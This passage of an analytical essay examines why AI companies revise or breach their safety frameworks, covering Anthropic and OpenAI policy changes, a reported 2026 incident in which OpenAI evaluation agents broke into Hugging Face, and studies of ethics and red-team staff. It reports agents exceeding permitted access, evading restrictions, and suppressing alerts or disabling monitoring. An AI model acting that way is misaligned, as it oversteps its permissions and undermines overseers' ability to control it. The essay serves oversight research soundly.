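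In a much larger change in February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause on its own. The company was concerned about less careful rivals, and it also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold and that governments had done less than it had hoped. It replaced the commitment with regular public reports on risk and a published list of safety goals.

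Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had read a draft and found the change understandable. But he worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm. This concern closely matches Vaughan's "normalization of deviance".

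Anthropic's argument about competitors may be correct, but it could have foreseen them just as easily in 2023, when it made the promise. A commitment to stop is useful mainly when stopping is hard, and the company gave this one up as it became harder to keep. Anthropic at least published the new text and its reasons, so the public could see what it had lost, which it can't do when staff quietly ignore a rule.

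### Whether revisions follow safety findings or rivals

Barkett and colleagues proposed comparing the dates of policy changes with those of safety findings and competitors' moves. The table makes this comparison for five changes. It includes the February 2026 note on GPT-5.3-Codex because the note narrowed a requirement, although OpenAI called it a clarification.

| Change | Effect | Circumstances | Better explanation |
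|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Clearer wording, but a longer interval between tests | Review of the policy's first year | Learning from experience |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | New misalignment safeguards, but no "medium" level and a clause on matching rivals | OpenAI cited experience, faster releases and a growing number of developers | Mixed |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | About a week before Claude Opus 4, the first model released under that standard | The company's own launch |
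| OpenAI, February 2026 | Misalignment safeguards apply only with long-range autonomy | Announced with the model that would otherwise have needed them | The company's own launch |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | No commitment to pause alone | Anthropic cited competitors, weak regulation and unclear tests | Mostly competition |

These five changes were chosen because they caused arguments, so they can't establish a trend, but they do show a gap in the proposed test. Two of the five came just before or alongside a launch by the company that made the change. Researchers who recorded only what competitors were doing would miss that timing, so they should also record each company's own release dates. Timing alone would still not prove motive, because a launch is also when staff read the rules most carefully and discover which ones are badly drafted.

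OpenAI's 2025 revision shows why researchers need to compare whole documents. Stein-Perlman noticed that the company had dropped a commitment to test specially trained versions of its models without highlighting this among its changes. OpenAI also replaced a promise of independent audits with a promise of outside testing when "we deem that a deployment warrants" it. He said OpenAI had ignored the earlier promise, and called the new one "weaker but more honest". A count of broken promises would fall after a change like that, even if nobody at the company did anything differently.

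He thought the revision improved mainly by taking misalignment inside the company seriously. Ten months later, when a model first reached the level that seemed to require those safeguards, OpenAI said they did not apply.

### Who decided, and why

Published documents usually name the committee involved but don't describe any internal debate. OpenAI's spokesperson said the Safety Advisory Group had confirmed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. The company has not said who noticed the ambiguous wording, when they noticed it (beyond "recently"), or whether anyone wanted to delay the release until the safeguards were ready.

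The date when staff first recorded the narrower interpretation would help show whether they held it sincerely. They probably did if they recorded it before the test results arrived. If it first appeared after the results had put the model at High, they more likely adopted it because of the launch. In either case, the documents can't show whether they were worried about a deadline, a rival or a bonus.

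Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI documents the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, so the records should exist. Employees can ask for a summary, but outsiders have no such right, and even subpoenas may not produce the records. In the complaint about the July incident, the California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to people outside the company.

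## Warnings overridden: OpenAI before the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to do this, but people there had chosen to run the evaluation without some of the company's usual safeguards. They also let it continue after an alert and restarted testing after fixing only part of the problem. Two employees had warned executives about how the company monitored its tests. This case therefore offers some evidence of what insiders told each other, whereas outsiders had only documents to compare in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute.

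### What people knew before the break-in

OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on 26 August with a longer technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) summarized the technical report. The table combines these sources with the employees' warnings, which the New York Times revealed a month later.

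| Date (2026) | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Months before the incident | Two employees believed that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests | They emailed executives, who replied that testing had to move quickly |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, and agents going online without permission | Testing continued |
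| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the message board | On-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | The agents' activity had knocked out an internal service | Security staff repaired the service, and evaluations resumed |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected |
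| 19–21 July | A new alert led investigators to OpenAI's own agents | Staff began stopping the evaluation, and OpenAI told the public |

One team at OpenAI knew of the first warning in late May, so The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* is imprecise when it says that OpenAI "knew in late May". According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the message board and did not understand what the agents' communication meant. But the people who responded to the June alert had traced it to the same message board. If they did so at the time, on-call staff had this crucial information eight days before those leaders needed it.

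This may explain why the July repair was only partial. The security team closed a known hole, removed exposed passwords and similar credentials, and rebuilt the service. These were sensible steps after a security failure, but they didn't address why agents kept exceeding their permitted limits. By 8 July the agents had found new ways around the restrictions.

The June decision is harder to judge because OpenAI has not explained why the on-call staff thought the evaluation could continue. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the company's report contained essentially none of its employees' reasoning. On-call staff may see many alerts that turn out to be harmless, and stopping a large evaluation for each one would be expensive. OpenAI seems unsure how much to blame the staff. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have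 triggered an earlier response", but in the blog post published the same day it wrote "should have".

In June, OpenAI staff apparently needed a reason to stop a test after an alert. The company has since changed this for the most severe alerts, and responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Two employees and an answer about release dates

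*OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried in Business Standard, reports that two employees emailed top executives to say they worried OpenAI was not appropriately monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move forward as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols afterwards.

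The reporters viewed the messages, which makes them better evidence than an employee's memory of a meeting. The claim that nothing changed depends more on the word of the two employees, who were not authorized to speak publicly. It is unclear whether, when they replied, the executives had heard about the agents' behavior in late May, or whether the emails concerned the same tests that later went wrong. OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported issues, according to a summary of the New York Times article.

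The executives reportedly answered by pointing to the release date, which treats the safety step as a delay. They could have argued that the monitoring was adequate, or that the models were too weak to need more of it. Either argument might have been wrong, but it would have addressed the risk.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to track and appropriately investigate any potential violation reported by staff "or otherwise identified", so the employees did not need to use a special form. But the duty covers only potential violations of the framework, so it matters whether weak monitoring of an internal test could be one.

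### Which promises covered an internal test

OpenAI admits it ran the evaluation without the protections it gives customers. Its automated monitors, which checked models' reasoning for signs of misbehavior, covered many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not this evaluation. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

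The omission would be a breach only if the framework required those safeguards, and its text is unclear on that point. The model mainly responsible for the break-in was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, but the framework also covers agents deployed only inside the company if they represent "a substantial increase in the capability frontier". OpenAI does not say in its account whether the Safety Advisory Group, which settles doubtful cases, considered this one.

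If the framework did apply, the requirement disputed in February, which calls for misalignment safeguards in large-scale internal deployment, might apply too. OpenAI treated GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, as High in cybersecurity. In February, the company argued that the model at issue then lacked long-range autonomy, but that argument is hard to repeat for agents that worked for days without direction. OpenAI could still argue that running a test is not "deployment".

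That argument has some basis, because OpenAI runs these evaluations partly to find out which safeguards a model needs. A rule that takes effect only after the results are in cannot protect anyone during the test. In the framework, OpenAI promises to "start to work on" safeguards before it has made a formal decision if a model seems likely to cross a threshold. This partly addresses the problem, but starting work is a much weaker obligation than having the safeguards in place.

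OpenAI had also made promises to California that, unlike the framework, were legally binding from the start. When the state's Attorney General cleared its restructuring in 2025, OpenAI agreed to security commitments that included an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. If "each model" includes research models, the committee should have reviewed this one, but outsiders don't know whether it did.

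### The dispute over the "Critical" threshold

In July, critics made the more serious accusation that OpenAI's model had reached Critical, the framework's highest level. OpenAI had promised that if a model became Critical in cybersecurity, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security standards strong enough for that level.

A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

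- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

Nathan Calvin of Encode told Nolan that the model "looks awfully like" it met the definition. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought so too on a "plain reading", because the model had worked independently for a weekend and tried different approaches. But he acknowledged that the words "all severity levels" were a difficulty, because the flaws the agents used may not have included the most serious kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system.

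Johnston's doubt affects only the first condition. The second doesn't mention severity, and the agents had even less than a high-level goal to attack Hugging Face, since nobody had asked them to attack it. OpenAI could reasonably object that one successful attack does not show a general ability to defeat well-defended targets, and that hundreds of agents pooled their work, while the framework defines the threshold by what a model can do. Neither objection would have let OpenAI treat the model as ordinary, because the framework requires extra safeguards during development for models that OpenAI forecasts will become Critical, as well as for those that already are.

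OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold in July, and said it would publish its findings after a review. It answered indirectly on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra, a model not involved in the break-in, was the first the company was designating Critical, so the July model had never received that designation. Neither that announcement nor the August account explains why the July model did not qualify.

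OpenAI had an obvious reason not to label the July model Critical, because it would have had to concede that it had tested a Critical model with fewer safeguards than it gave its customers. That isn't evidence that its judgment was wrong, and Astra may well be much more capable. But Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, asked OpenAI in July to explain how the threshold works if the incident did not cross it, and OpenAI still needs to answer him. OpenAI isolated the July model after the incident, so the label might have changed little for that model, and an explanation would mainly help with the next one.

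### The August pause and the plan to rewrite the framework

After the incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. The pause applied to reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run remained on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. On 7 August, OpenAI also said it was slowing work on Astra because of the model's hacking abilities, and it had told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

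Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called the pause the first time OpenAI had halted any development over safety. The pause is some evidence against Coggins and colleagues' view that the framework guarantees nothing, because OpenAI cited a threshold in the framework when it accepted a costly delay. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its later accounts say that the pause followed the incident and served to strengthen the systems it used for training. The break-in was probably much of the reason for the pause, and the threshold alone might have caused a shorter delay or none.

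The pause also covered only part of "further development". OpenAI continued smaller-scale work, including some training and testing of Astra that met its new security requirements. It restarted the largest run on 28 August, four days before it declared Astra Critical. Whether this kept the promise depends on whether the new requirements met the "Critical standard" mentioned in the framework. OpenAI had not yet written that standard in April 2025, and OpenAI itself decided when its new safeguards were good enough. It also judged them sufficient to release Astra.

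OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August it said it was rewriting the document, most of which dates to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. But when it designated Astra two weeks later, it used the definition from April 2025 and mentioned no new version. This was not a breach, because OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first. But it meant OpenAI had to decide what a Critical model required while a model it thought was Critical was waiting for release.

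The rewrite will be a good case for the test that Barkett and colleagues proposed. It follows a safety failure rather than a rival's launch, so if OpenAI is learning, the new text should be stricter or more precise. OpenAI could define "all severity levels" and state that the safeguards apply to evaluations. If the text instead gives the company more discretion over its own tests, the incident will have led to a weaker rule.

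### California's lawsuit

A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI after the break-in, claiming that the model had operated without adequate safeguards or oversight, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments adequately and misled the public about safety. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. No court has ruled on these allegations.

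According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also alleges that the company had told the public about only 27 of those cases.

OpenAI did not necessarily hide the other incidents. Some may have been minor, and it may have discovered others after it published its reports. In *Deviant Machines* (November 2026), an analysis of that year's AI incidents, Georgetown University researchers Lemieux and Abouzeid note that OpenAI said reviewing its activity logs would take months. They also think that nearly all the incidents they studied fall outside California's mandatory reporting rules, though they leave the legal question to others. The dates on which OpenAI learned of each incident would show how much it knew when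 it chose what to publish.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to respond to the incident, including publishing technical and independent reports, and had cooperated with the Attorney General. His first point is fair, since other companies have had similar incidents, but it doesn't address the allegation about warnings, which concerns what OpenAI's own staff knew and did.

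Bonta also uses OpenAI's own research against it, including an October report that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This could discourage companies from publishing such findings, though the allegation about the 80 incidents gives them a reason not to publish too little.

The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000 across both defendants, which would do little to deter a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted a misleading statement to each of a million users as a separate violation, they would total $5 billion. Unless the court counts violations per user, the orders and the claim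 on profits matter much more than the penalties.

### Testing exemption, production pressure or drift

The testing exemption best explains why the safeguards were missing. OpenAI says it did not enable the same protections as in its products because the evaluations were meant to reveal what its models could do. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute also ran cybersecurity evaluations without the safeguards used in products, and the institute did so deliberately.

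However, the reason for the exemption justifies removing only some of those safeguards. Testers have to remove a model's refusals to see what it can do, but they can still monitor it. Alerting staff when a model leaves the test environment need not change how well it performs inside. OpenAI therefore had a good reason to test a less restricted model, but not to leave the test unmonitored.

Production pressure better explains why the gap remained after employees objected. The reported emails are direct evidence of that pressure, and nothing comparable has emerged about the Meta product leader's bots or the edits to Grok. But the main model in the break-in was never meant for release, so a launch date can't fully explain how OpenAI tested it. The release schedule may have shaped the company's testing in general, or the research team may have had its own pressures. Managers would also have a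 reason to limit monitoring even without a deadline, because OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors.

The weeks before the break-in resemble Vaughan's account of *Challenger*, in which engineers found damage, fixed what looked like a local cause and carried on. The New York Times reported that employees and outside researchers saw a wider pattern of OpenAI not prioritizing security, and that the company initially disregarded researchers who reported bugs. Lemieux and Abouzeid still call normalization of deviance only a hypothesis in this case, because "one episode per organization cannot show repeated acceptance". They find that the evidence better fits an incubation period, in which warnings build up without anyone recognizing what they mean.

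Their caution is right, and OpenAI's account gives another reason for it. NASA's booster engineers knew what they had accepted before, but the OpenAI leaders who handled the July outage apparently did not know what the other team had seen in May, so they cannot have grown used to it. OpenAI's case fits Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy better, because the division of work kept the warnings apart without anyone needing to hide them.

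The on-call staff, however, may have seen many such alerts. Normalization would be a good explanation if OpenAI's records showed that they let tests continue after increasingly serious alerts, each time citing the last test that had ended without harm. If the June alert was the first of its kind, the decision to continue was more likely an ordinary mistake.

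## What staff say in interviews and surveys

The two OpenAI employees who warned executives about monitoring left emails that reporters could read. Most people who lose an argument about safety leave no such record, so researchers have to ask them what happened. Most of this research is about "responsible AI", a broad label for work on fairness, privacy, transparency and safety, rather than breaches of published model policies specifically. It is better evidence about the conditions in which staff work than about why anyone committed a specific breach.

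### Launch dates and targets

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on AI ethics at technology companies. They recruited through a list of 85 professionals, referrals and LinkedIn's recommendations, and contacted more than 150 people. At most one in six agreed to talk. Some of those who refused cited nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

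Interviewees mostly found their colleagues friendly until a recommendation threatened a launch date. One former employee recalled teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Companies judged teams on figures such as revenue and monthly users, and ethics work had no comparable number. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by adding safeguards that slowed users down, but never saw any. Frequent reorganizations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

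Ethics staff usually couldn't require a change, so they had to persuade people. One staff member avoided the word "ethics" and offered to help teams "make a better product". The companies had ethics policies and staff but followed their advice inconsistently, which Ali and colleagues call decoupling. The interviews fit incentives and weak enforcement about equally well as explanations, because the pressure to meet a launch date matters less when someone has the power to delay the launch.

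Only four of the 25 worked in machine learning without an ethics role, so the study mainly records what ethics staff think of product teams. One director outside ethics work said he had never needed to consult his company's fairness team and that ethical problems rarely arose because the company was "well-managed". Academics had repeatedly criticized that company for racial bias in its algorithms. Still, a product manager might have said that in some of these disputes, ethics staff gave major advice just before a launch, and one of the ethics staff admitted that this happened.

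Companies have become more formal about responsible AI since then. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. The older studies often found that technical teams paid little attention to their company's principles. Newer ones report mandatory checklists, internal audits and specialist jobs, and at some companies good documentation now counts toward an employee's performance targets. But more than 120 of the 161 studies mention companies giving responsible AI lower priority than other development work, and the most recent ones still do. In studies from 2024 and 2025, staff said that short deadlines left time for only superficial bias checks.

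The figure of 120 is the number of papers that mention the problem, whether one interviewee raised it or all of them did. It shows that the complaint is very common among the kind of staff who agree to these interviews, but not how often a deadline leads to a breach.

### Safety tests that come last

Red teaming means attacking a model to find out how it fails. A company's promise to test before release depends on what happens to the red team's findings. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) asked 17 people in China about this, all of whom did red teaming or worked closely with it. They recruited participants through LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then through referrals. Five of the 17 were university researchers, and more than half had under a year's experience.

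Red teams are meant to imagine possible harms, attack the system, write up what they find and suggest repairs to the developers. But 11 interviewees described testing that began after developers had built the product, and four described testing just before release. By then a serious finding could mean expensive rework. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the "blue team", which defends the system, needed to win to avoid trouble later. When another tester's team broke into a weather prediction system and paused its sensors, leaders became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. They had liked the team's earlier work, which they thought they could use to promote the product.

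Red teams also lacked status. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. A finding from an intern is easier to ignore than an equally good one from a senior engineer.

Testers' findings seem to have had more influence when an outsider controlled the release. A woman who tested an app for trying on clothes and makeup said early results fell short of Apple's App Store requirements, which put the company under a lot of pressure. Her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides, but the director could not overrule Apple. This is only one anecdote, and some of the tests she described were ordinary ones, such as checking how the app performed on a weak network.

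The clearest evidence of decoupling in the study comes from companies that carried out their tests. An expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make the chatbot produce them. At a social media company, each member of a four-person team watched for a different set of keywords. Staff can complete such a narrow check perfectly and still miss a chatbot that gives dangerous advice in ordinary words. Ren and colleagues connect this to "means-ends decoupling", in which people follow a procedure that does little to achieve its purpose. This differs from the decoupling Meyer and Rowan described, in which managers avoided inspection.

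An engineer at an e-commerce company gave a more calculating reason for doing little. She said regulators were unlikely to single her company out, so it put shareholders first, and on safety compliance "we'll aim to be the second least". Her reasoning is close to Becker's formula, since she saw a low chance of detection and a commercial gain. But she was talking about government rules, and staff at OpenAI or Anthropic may not think the same way about their own companies' policies.

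### Rules that seem vague or irrelevant

More than 100 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed report that guidance was too abstract for staff to apply. For example, someone who recommended fairness tools to engineers told Ali and colleagues that the engineers asked what score they had to reach, perhaps 80% or 85%, and that there was often no clear answer. When a company publishes a principle without such a number, each team has to choose its own.

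Vagueness and time pressure also make each other worse. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026), a study of AI practitioners, found that "ambiguous policies and rapid development cycles" gradually weakened their intention to build systems responsibly. A team close to launch doesn't have time to interpret a vague rule. Interviewees may then blame either the deadline or the wording, when both contributed.

Some staff don't try to interpret the rule. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers worked with one technology organization that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible AI procedures. In 2023 they sat in on three governance meetings, eight project meetings and four working sessions, and interviewed two supporters of the procedures and three data scientists. They had planned to improve the templates and checklists, but found that practitioners' resistance to using them at all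 was a more urgent problem.

The objection in the study's title resembles the testing exemption, because in both cases someone can approve of a rule but believe it doesn't apply to their own work. Rewording the checklist won't help with a data scientist who never opens it. A short compulsory question at the start of each project, with someone else checking the answer, would be more likely to work.

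### Whether staff know how to report a breach

There is little survey evidence on whether staff at the leading AI companies know their own companies' internal rules. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns about AI companies, has interviewed current and former insiders about their companies' systems for reporting concerns. In its 2025 *Call on AI Companies*, AIWI said that many of them did not know, understand or trust their company's system. One was "not well-informed" about it and felt uncomfortable asking. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for making a report, rather than dismissal. AIWI did not say how many people it had interviewed or how it chose them, and it was campaigning for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The interviews therefore show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

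An anonymous survey could provide a better estimate. AIWI has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to answer questions about concerns they could raise, barriers to speaking up and how companies assess reports. It has promised a report but doesn't appear to have published any results. AIWI also has to verify that anonymous respondents work at these companies, which it plans to do by asking trivia that only insiders would know and looking for suspicious patterns in how people complete the form. It promises "no metadata collection" but also says it will monitor metadata on survey completion, which may put off the most nervous employees.

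Their nervousness may be justified. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, showing that people who had reported internally first accounted for 75% of successful whistleblower cases and 95% of documented retaliation cases. If they also made up 75% of all whistleblowers, they suffered retaliation about six times as often as the others. This estimate is rough because successful whistleblowers may differ from the rest, but a difference is plausible because a company can retaliate more easily against someone it can identify.

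### Insiders who talk to reporters and courts

In November 2026, more than two dozen sources described a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether their unreleased models were safe enough to release (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*, Axios). Researchers and other employees feared that executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

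Axios had two dozen sources, which is a lot for a news story, and their fears are consistent with the interview studies. But they were predicting what executives would do, not describing a breach. Some may have talked to Axios because they had lost an argument, and colleagues who thought the safeguards were adequate had less reason to talk to a reporter.

Sworn testimony is more reliable in one respect, because lawyers can cross-examine the witness. In spring 2026, a jury in Oakland heard Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its nonprofit mission. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI until it dissolved her team in 2024, testified that the company had shifted its focus from research toward products, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. She also testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board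 evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Campbell said that the model posed no great risk but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents for more powerful ones. Her concern resembles Vaughan's point that a harmless exception makes the next one easier.

Musk's lawyers chose Campbell because her evidence helped them. OpenAI's lawyers got her to concede that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI had a better approach to safety than Musk's own company, xAI. Other witnesses said less about safety procedures. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified that chief executive Sam Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

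Musk's lawyer also argued that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said that none was needed. An expert on nonprofits testified that a board should not tolerate such conduct, but he was only assuming that the lawyer's account was true. The jury sided with Altman, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported, and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict does not settle whether OpenAI followed its safety procedures, because Musk's claims were about its nonprofit mission.

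People who speak publicly have often raised their concerns internally first. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases for *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up* and published 22, six of which involved named people from AI and other technology companies. In all six, the people had first gone through internal channels. People have less reason to go to a reporter when a manager fixes the problem, so public witnesses come disproportionately from cases where internal reporting failed. The company also changed something afterward in all six cases, but AIWI picked the cases, and people who spoke up without effect are less likely to become well known.

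Fear keeps other staff from speaking openly. By late July 2026, 1,134 people had signed a public statement by staff at AI companies, and 267 of them had withheld their names, according to akrolsmir's copy of the *Pacing the Frontier* list (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist. Some of the 267 may value their privacy, but if nearly a quarter of signatories stay anonymous on a statement their bosses endorse, many more would presumably do so when accusing those bosses of breaking a policy.

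### Excuses and penalties in a survey from outside AI

Interviewees at AI companies rarely describe their own violations. Computer security research has asked employees more directly when it would be acceptable to break a security policy. In *Neutralization*, Siponen and Vance (2010) tested the excuses that Sykes and Matza described alongside the sanctions that deterrence theory relies on, and found that the excuses were important in explaining violations.

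In their published questionnaire, Siponen and Vance asked respondents whether it was OK to violate the policy "if no harm is done", if the company had not advertised the policy, or "if you don't understand it". The last two justifications depend on poor communication, so a company can easily weaken them by explaining its rules and making sure that staff have read them. It is harder to change someone's belief that a violation is harmless.

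Agreeing that it is OK to break a rule under some condition is close to saying that one would break it, so a survey will tend to find that the two go together. It can't show whether the excuse came before the intention or resulted from it.

*High-Risk Deviant Decisions*, a later extension of this research, notes that earlier studies found that excuses can overcome the deterrent effect of sanctions, but that those sanctions were typically moderate and not career-ending. An engineer who could lose a highly paid job and valuable shares might find the same excuses less persuasive.

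### Why stated reasons can mislead

Staff most often blame incentives, especially launch dates and performance targets, followed by vague rules. Many also describe weak enforcement, though they tend to call it a lack of authority or support from leaders. They seldom mention carve-outs, perhaps because carve-outs matter less, or because people who rely on an exception see nothing to explain.

Staff in different countries, companies and jobs blame deadlines, which is some evidence that deadlines are a cause. But it is also the most comfortable answer to give. "We had no time" can describe production pressure, but it is also an example of what Sykes and Matza called denial of responsibility. An engineer who would have skipped a required test anyway can say it as sincerely as one who wanted to run it.

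The interviewer can affect the answers too. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) reports on a workshop with eight employees of one company. The lead researcher was also the company's AI governance officer. Participation was voluntary and the company promised that refusing would not affect anyone's job, but the answers could not be fully anonymous. Few people in that position would tell the officer that they ignored a policy because nobody checked.

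Better evidence would compare what people say with what they did. The table suggests how to check four common answers.

| What staff say | Another possible cause | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| "We had no time" | The team doesn't value the test | Whether it runs the test when a launch slips |
| "The policy was too vague" | Nobody wanted to hear a clear answer | Whether anyone asked the policy team before launch |
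| "The rule doesn't apply to my model" | The exemption is convenient | Whether they would exempt another team's similar model |
| "Leaders don't care about safety" | Leaders considered the objection and disagreed | Budgets, minutes and launches that leaders delayed |

Researchers have rarely made such comparisons. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews, but only three observed people as they worked (a method called contextual inquiry) and only two ran controlled experiments.

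## Experiments on targets, vague rules and ready excuses

Experiments can test the explanations that staff give in interviews by randomly assigning people a target, an unclear rule or an excuse and comparing what the groups do. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on engineers deciding whether to follow a model policy. Most participants in the existing experiments were students playing word or dice games for a few dollars, and researchers usually measured lying or selfishness.

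### Targets and near misses

Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2004), in *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior*, gave 154 undergraduates seven one-minute rounds to make as many English words as they could from seven letters, with different letters each round. The researchers asked one group to do its best and gave the other two a goal of nine words per round, which only about one person in ten had reached in a pilot test. Students in one goal group earned $2 for each round in which they reached nine words, while everyone else received a flat $10.

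Afterwards the students checked their own work with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to report whether they had made nine valid words. The researchers left the room, and the students put their workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes, so lying seemed impossible to detect. But each student had received a unique set of letters in a final round, so the researchers could match the two documents without learning anyone's name.

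| Group | Students | Overstated at least one round | Claimed nine words after making eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do your best | 57 | 10.5% | 4 of 27 rounds (15%) |
| Goal without a reward | 44 | 22.7% | 10 of 29 rounds (34%) |
| Goal with $2 per success | 53 | 30.2% | 16 of 33 rounds (48%) |

Even in the paid group, most students never overstated their results. Those who did tended to lie about near misses. Students with a goal who both lied and admitted failure at least once averaged 7.5 words in the rounds they lied about and 5 in the rounds they reported honestly. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that a small lie is easier to justify and that narrowly missing a goal is more painful. An AI team that has run 18 of 20 required tests may be similarly tempted to call the work complete, so reviewers should look most closely at reports that only just meet the requirement.

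Some of the false claims were probably mistakes, such as counting a word that isn't in the dictionary. The do-your-best group gives a rough idea of how many, because its members had little reason to lie and still wrongly claimed to have made nine words in 15% of their near misses. Mistakes alone don't easily explain the higher rates in the other groups.

The evidence on goals without money is weak, however. The difference between 10.5% and 22.7% was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.10. The result for the paid group is stronger, but the two goal groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't show that the money added to the goal's effect.

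A follow-up, *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* (Welsh and Ordóñez, 2014), compared high, low, rising and falling goals over several rounds. The goals raised effort at first, according to W. P. Carey School of Business' *Do aggressive goals drive unethical behavior?* (2016), but Welsh and Ordóñez concluded that a series of hard goals wears down self-control and so leads to cheating. That explanation is doubtful, because many laboratories have since tried to reproduce this kind of loss of self-control and found little or no effect. Repeated goals could still encourage cheating in simpler ways, such as by creating more near misses.

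### Whether larger rewards increase lying

In *The Truth About Lies* (2019), Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig combined 558 experiments with about 44,000 choices to see when people lie, including whether they cheat more when they can make more money from it. In some experiments, participants privately rolled a die or flipped a coin and earned more for reporting a better result. In others, they reported how many number puzzles they had solved, or told another player which of two options would pay that player more.

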